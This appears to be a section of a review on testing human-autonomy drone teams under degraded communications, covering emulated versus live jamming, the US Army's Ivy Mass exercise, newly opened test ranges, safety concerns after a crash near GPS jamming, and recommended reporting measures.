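Few tests can use the real agent, crew and enemy at once. A hidden experimenter who plays the agent, as at Arizona State, can make the same mistake at the same moment for every crew, so the test can show how people respond to that mistake. It can't show how often real software would make the mistake, or what the software would do if a teammate went off script. Current language models can hold the pilot's side of the conversation, so testers can now repeat the most important missions with a real agent. The hidden experimenter is still useful for controlled comparisons,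 because the real agent's answers will vary from crew to crew.

A test with a modelled operator, such as Southern's, can show how delays affect the vehicles and their planning software, but not how people would adapt. Simulated missions are easy to run, so they are a good way to choose which link conditions to test with real crews.

Student crews are most useful for comparing conditions. If students lose far more targets to long outages than to short ones, professionals may well do the same, although their scores could be higher throughout. The comparison is less likely to hold for professionals when it depends on experience, as it did when novices stepped in earlier than experts to help a robot. A tester can check whether it holds by running a few professional crews through the same missions.

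Scripted faults start at a known time, so the tester can measure exactly how long a crew or an alarm takes to detect them. But when faults are frequent, crews learn to expect them, and alarms look more trustworthy. Suppose an alarm sounds in 90% of missions with a fault and 10% of missions without one. If half of the test missions contain a fault, 90% of its alarms are correct. If one in 50 field missions contains a fault, only about 16% are correct. So even if the detection rate carries over to the field, crews should trust the alarm less there than they did in the test.

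#### Emulated networks and live opponents

The US Army used both an emulated network and live jammers in Ivy Mass, a large exercise in Colorado in spring 2026. The exercise tested a new command network, not human-autonomy teams in particular. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes a small device that engineers installed between a vehicle's communications systems. It imitated jamming of satellite and cellular links without transmitting anything, so it couldn't disrupt civilian networks. It could also repeat the same outage, which testers need in order to compare two crews or two versions of the software. The throttled link in the DARPA Robotics Challenge was repeatable too.

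Unlike an emulator on a fixed schedule, the exercise's live opponents adapted when soldiers found a way around the jamming, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces*. They found that weakening the signal often worked better than blocking it. When soldiers recognized jamming, they used equipment to look for its source, but when the network merely worked badly, they suspected a problem on their end and spent time troubleshooting. A test with only complete outages would have missed this. The outage-detection score should therefore include whether the crew identified the cause.

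The emulator can't test every countermeasure either. Soldiers can't locate a jammer that isn't transmitting, and moving behind a hill won't help unless the emulator takes their position into account. It makes sense to use the emulator to measure the effect of known faults and a live opponent to find faults the testers didn't plan for. Testers can then add the opponent's most effective tactics to the emulator as new settings.

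Feeney also reports that accounts of soldiers overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds in Ivy Mass. This shows that the soldiers had much more practice, but not that a larger share of their attempts succeeded, because Feeney doesn't report how many failed.

### The search for places to jam drones

Live jamming is hard to arrange because it can affect aircraft and phones beyond the range. Domestic restrictions ruled out real GPS jamming even in Ivy Mass, so the Army imitated it with other devices. Albon reported in July 2025 that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office behind the Alaska trial, had formed a Range Strike Group to look for ways to give more companies access to realistic tests. One of the group's early tasks was to identify policy hurdles, since the Pentagon and the US aviation and communications regulators all have approval processes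 for tests that interfere with GPS or communications signals.

More ranges would not help much if each test used different measures. Defense One's *The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida* (2026) quotes the head of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as saying that US military organizations ran 67 tests between September and December. The task force couldn't see all the data in a way that let it compare systems tested in different places.

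By late 2026, companies had much better access to test ranges. In June, the Army secretary said the service would look into adding jamming to ranges, two of them according to CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing*. On August 7, the Army announced that it was opening four US ranges to private companies and working with partners to open a fifth in Morocco, according to U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026). Associated Press' *Army opens Michigan test range to small companies* (2026) reported that getting access could previously take 12 to 18 months and that the Army had pledged to grant it within 30 days. However, the Army could not guarantee a particular place or date, according to Sampson's *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (2026). In October, the Army added two sites in Indiana, according to Brest's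 *Army expands test ranges available for drone companies in Indiana* (2026).

The closest match to the original request was an event planned for Camp Grayling, Michigan, in the week of September 13, with jamming modeled on conditions in Ukraine. The Army expected to repeat it every three months. The August announcement offers the ranges to companies for their own research and development, and doesn't mention common scores or a plan to publish results. The search has produced more places to test, but as of early December no results on how well teams cope with jamming appear to be public.

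Safety may limit further expansion. On May 14, 2026, an air ambulance crashed into a ridge in New Mexico, killing all four people aboard, while the military was jamming GPS at the nearby White Sands Missile Range. Vincent (2026), in *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians*, reports that the aircraft had abruptly lost GPS. Investigators have not determined the cause. An industry group has asked the government to consider a larger range, because the effects of the White Sands tests reach well beyond the current range's boundary. Emulators avoid this danger, which is a good reason to use live jamming only for questions that require a live test.

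### What reviewers and officials ask for

Research on robot teams has a similar gap. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) review research on connected humanoid robots. They found that studies of robot coordination usually assume reliable communication, while studies of networks use artificial traffic or traffic from isolated tasks. They conclude that the effect of realistic network faults on team behavior remains unclear. Only two of the studies they reviewed report robots falling because of communication delays, and both used simulated robots.

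Nguyen and colleagues recommend consistent reporting for tests of walking robots instead of a single benchmark. This advice also applies to drone crews, though the findings about balance don't apply directly because walking robots can fall when a control message is late. Researchers should show how performance changes with delay, jitter and packet loss, and how long information stays useful. When people are involved, researchers should also measure how often those people intervene, how well they understand the situation and whether their trust matches the robot's reliability. If these figures had been reported for all 67 Pentagon tests, the task force could have compared the tests more easily, though differences in tasks and crews would have remained.

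Official US guidance now treats autonomous systems as a separate testing problem. A Department of Defense manual (DoD, 2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of autonomous systems and systems that use AI, and a guidebook (DoD, 2025) covers tests during development. DoD (2023) summarizes the department's general testing rules, which for cybersecurity require representative users and a realistic operating environment. The people involved can include maintainers, network administrators and the help desk as well as operators. A drone test on this principle would include whoever repairs the radio, because that person may be the first to work out that the fault is jamming.

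The policy on autonomous weapons is also changing. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 includes guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful (DoD, 2023). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Test results for an agent can go out of date even faster, because a software update may change what the agent does when the link fails. A tester who has saved the emulated outages can run the new version through the same missions before a crew relies on it.
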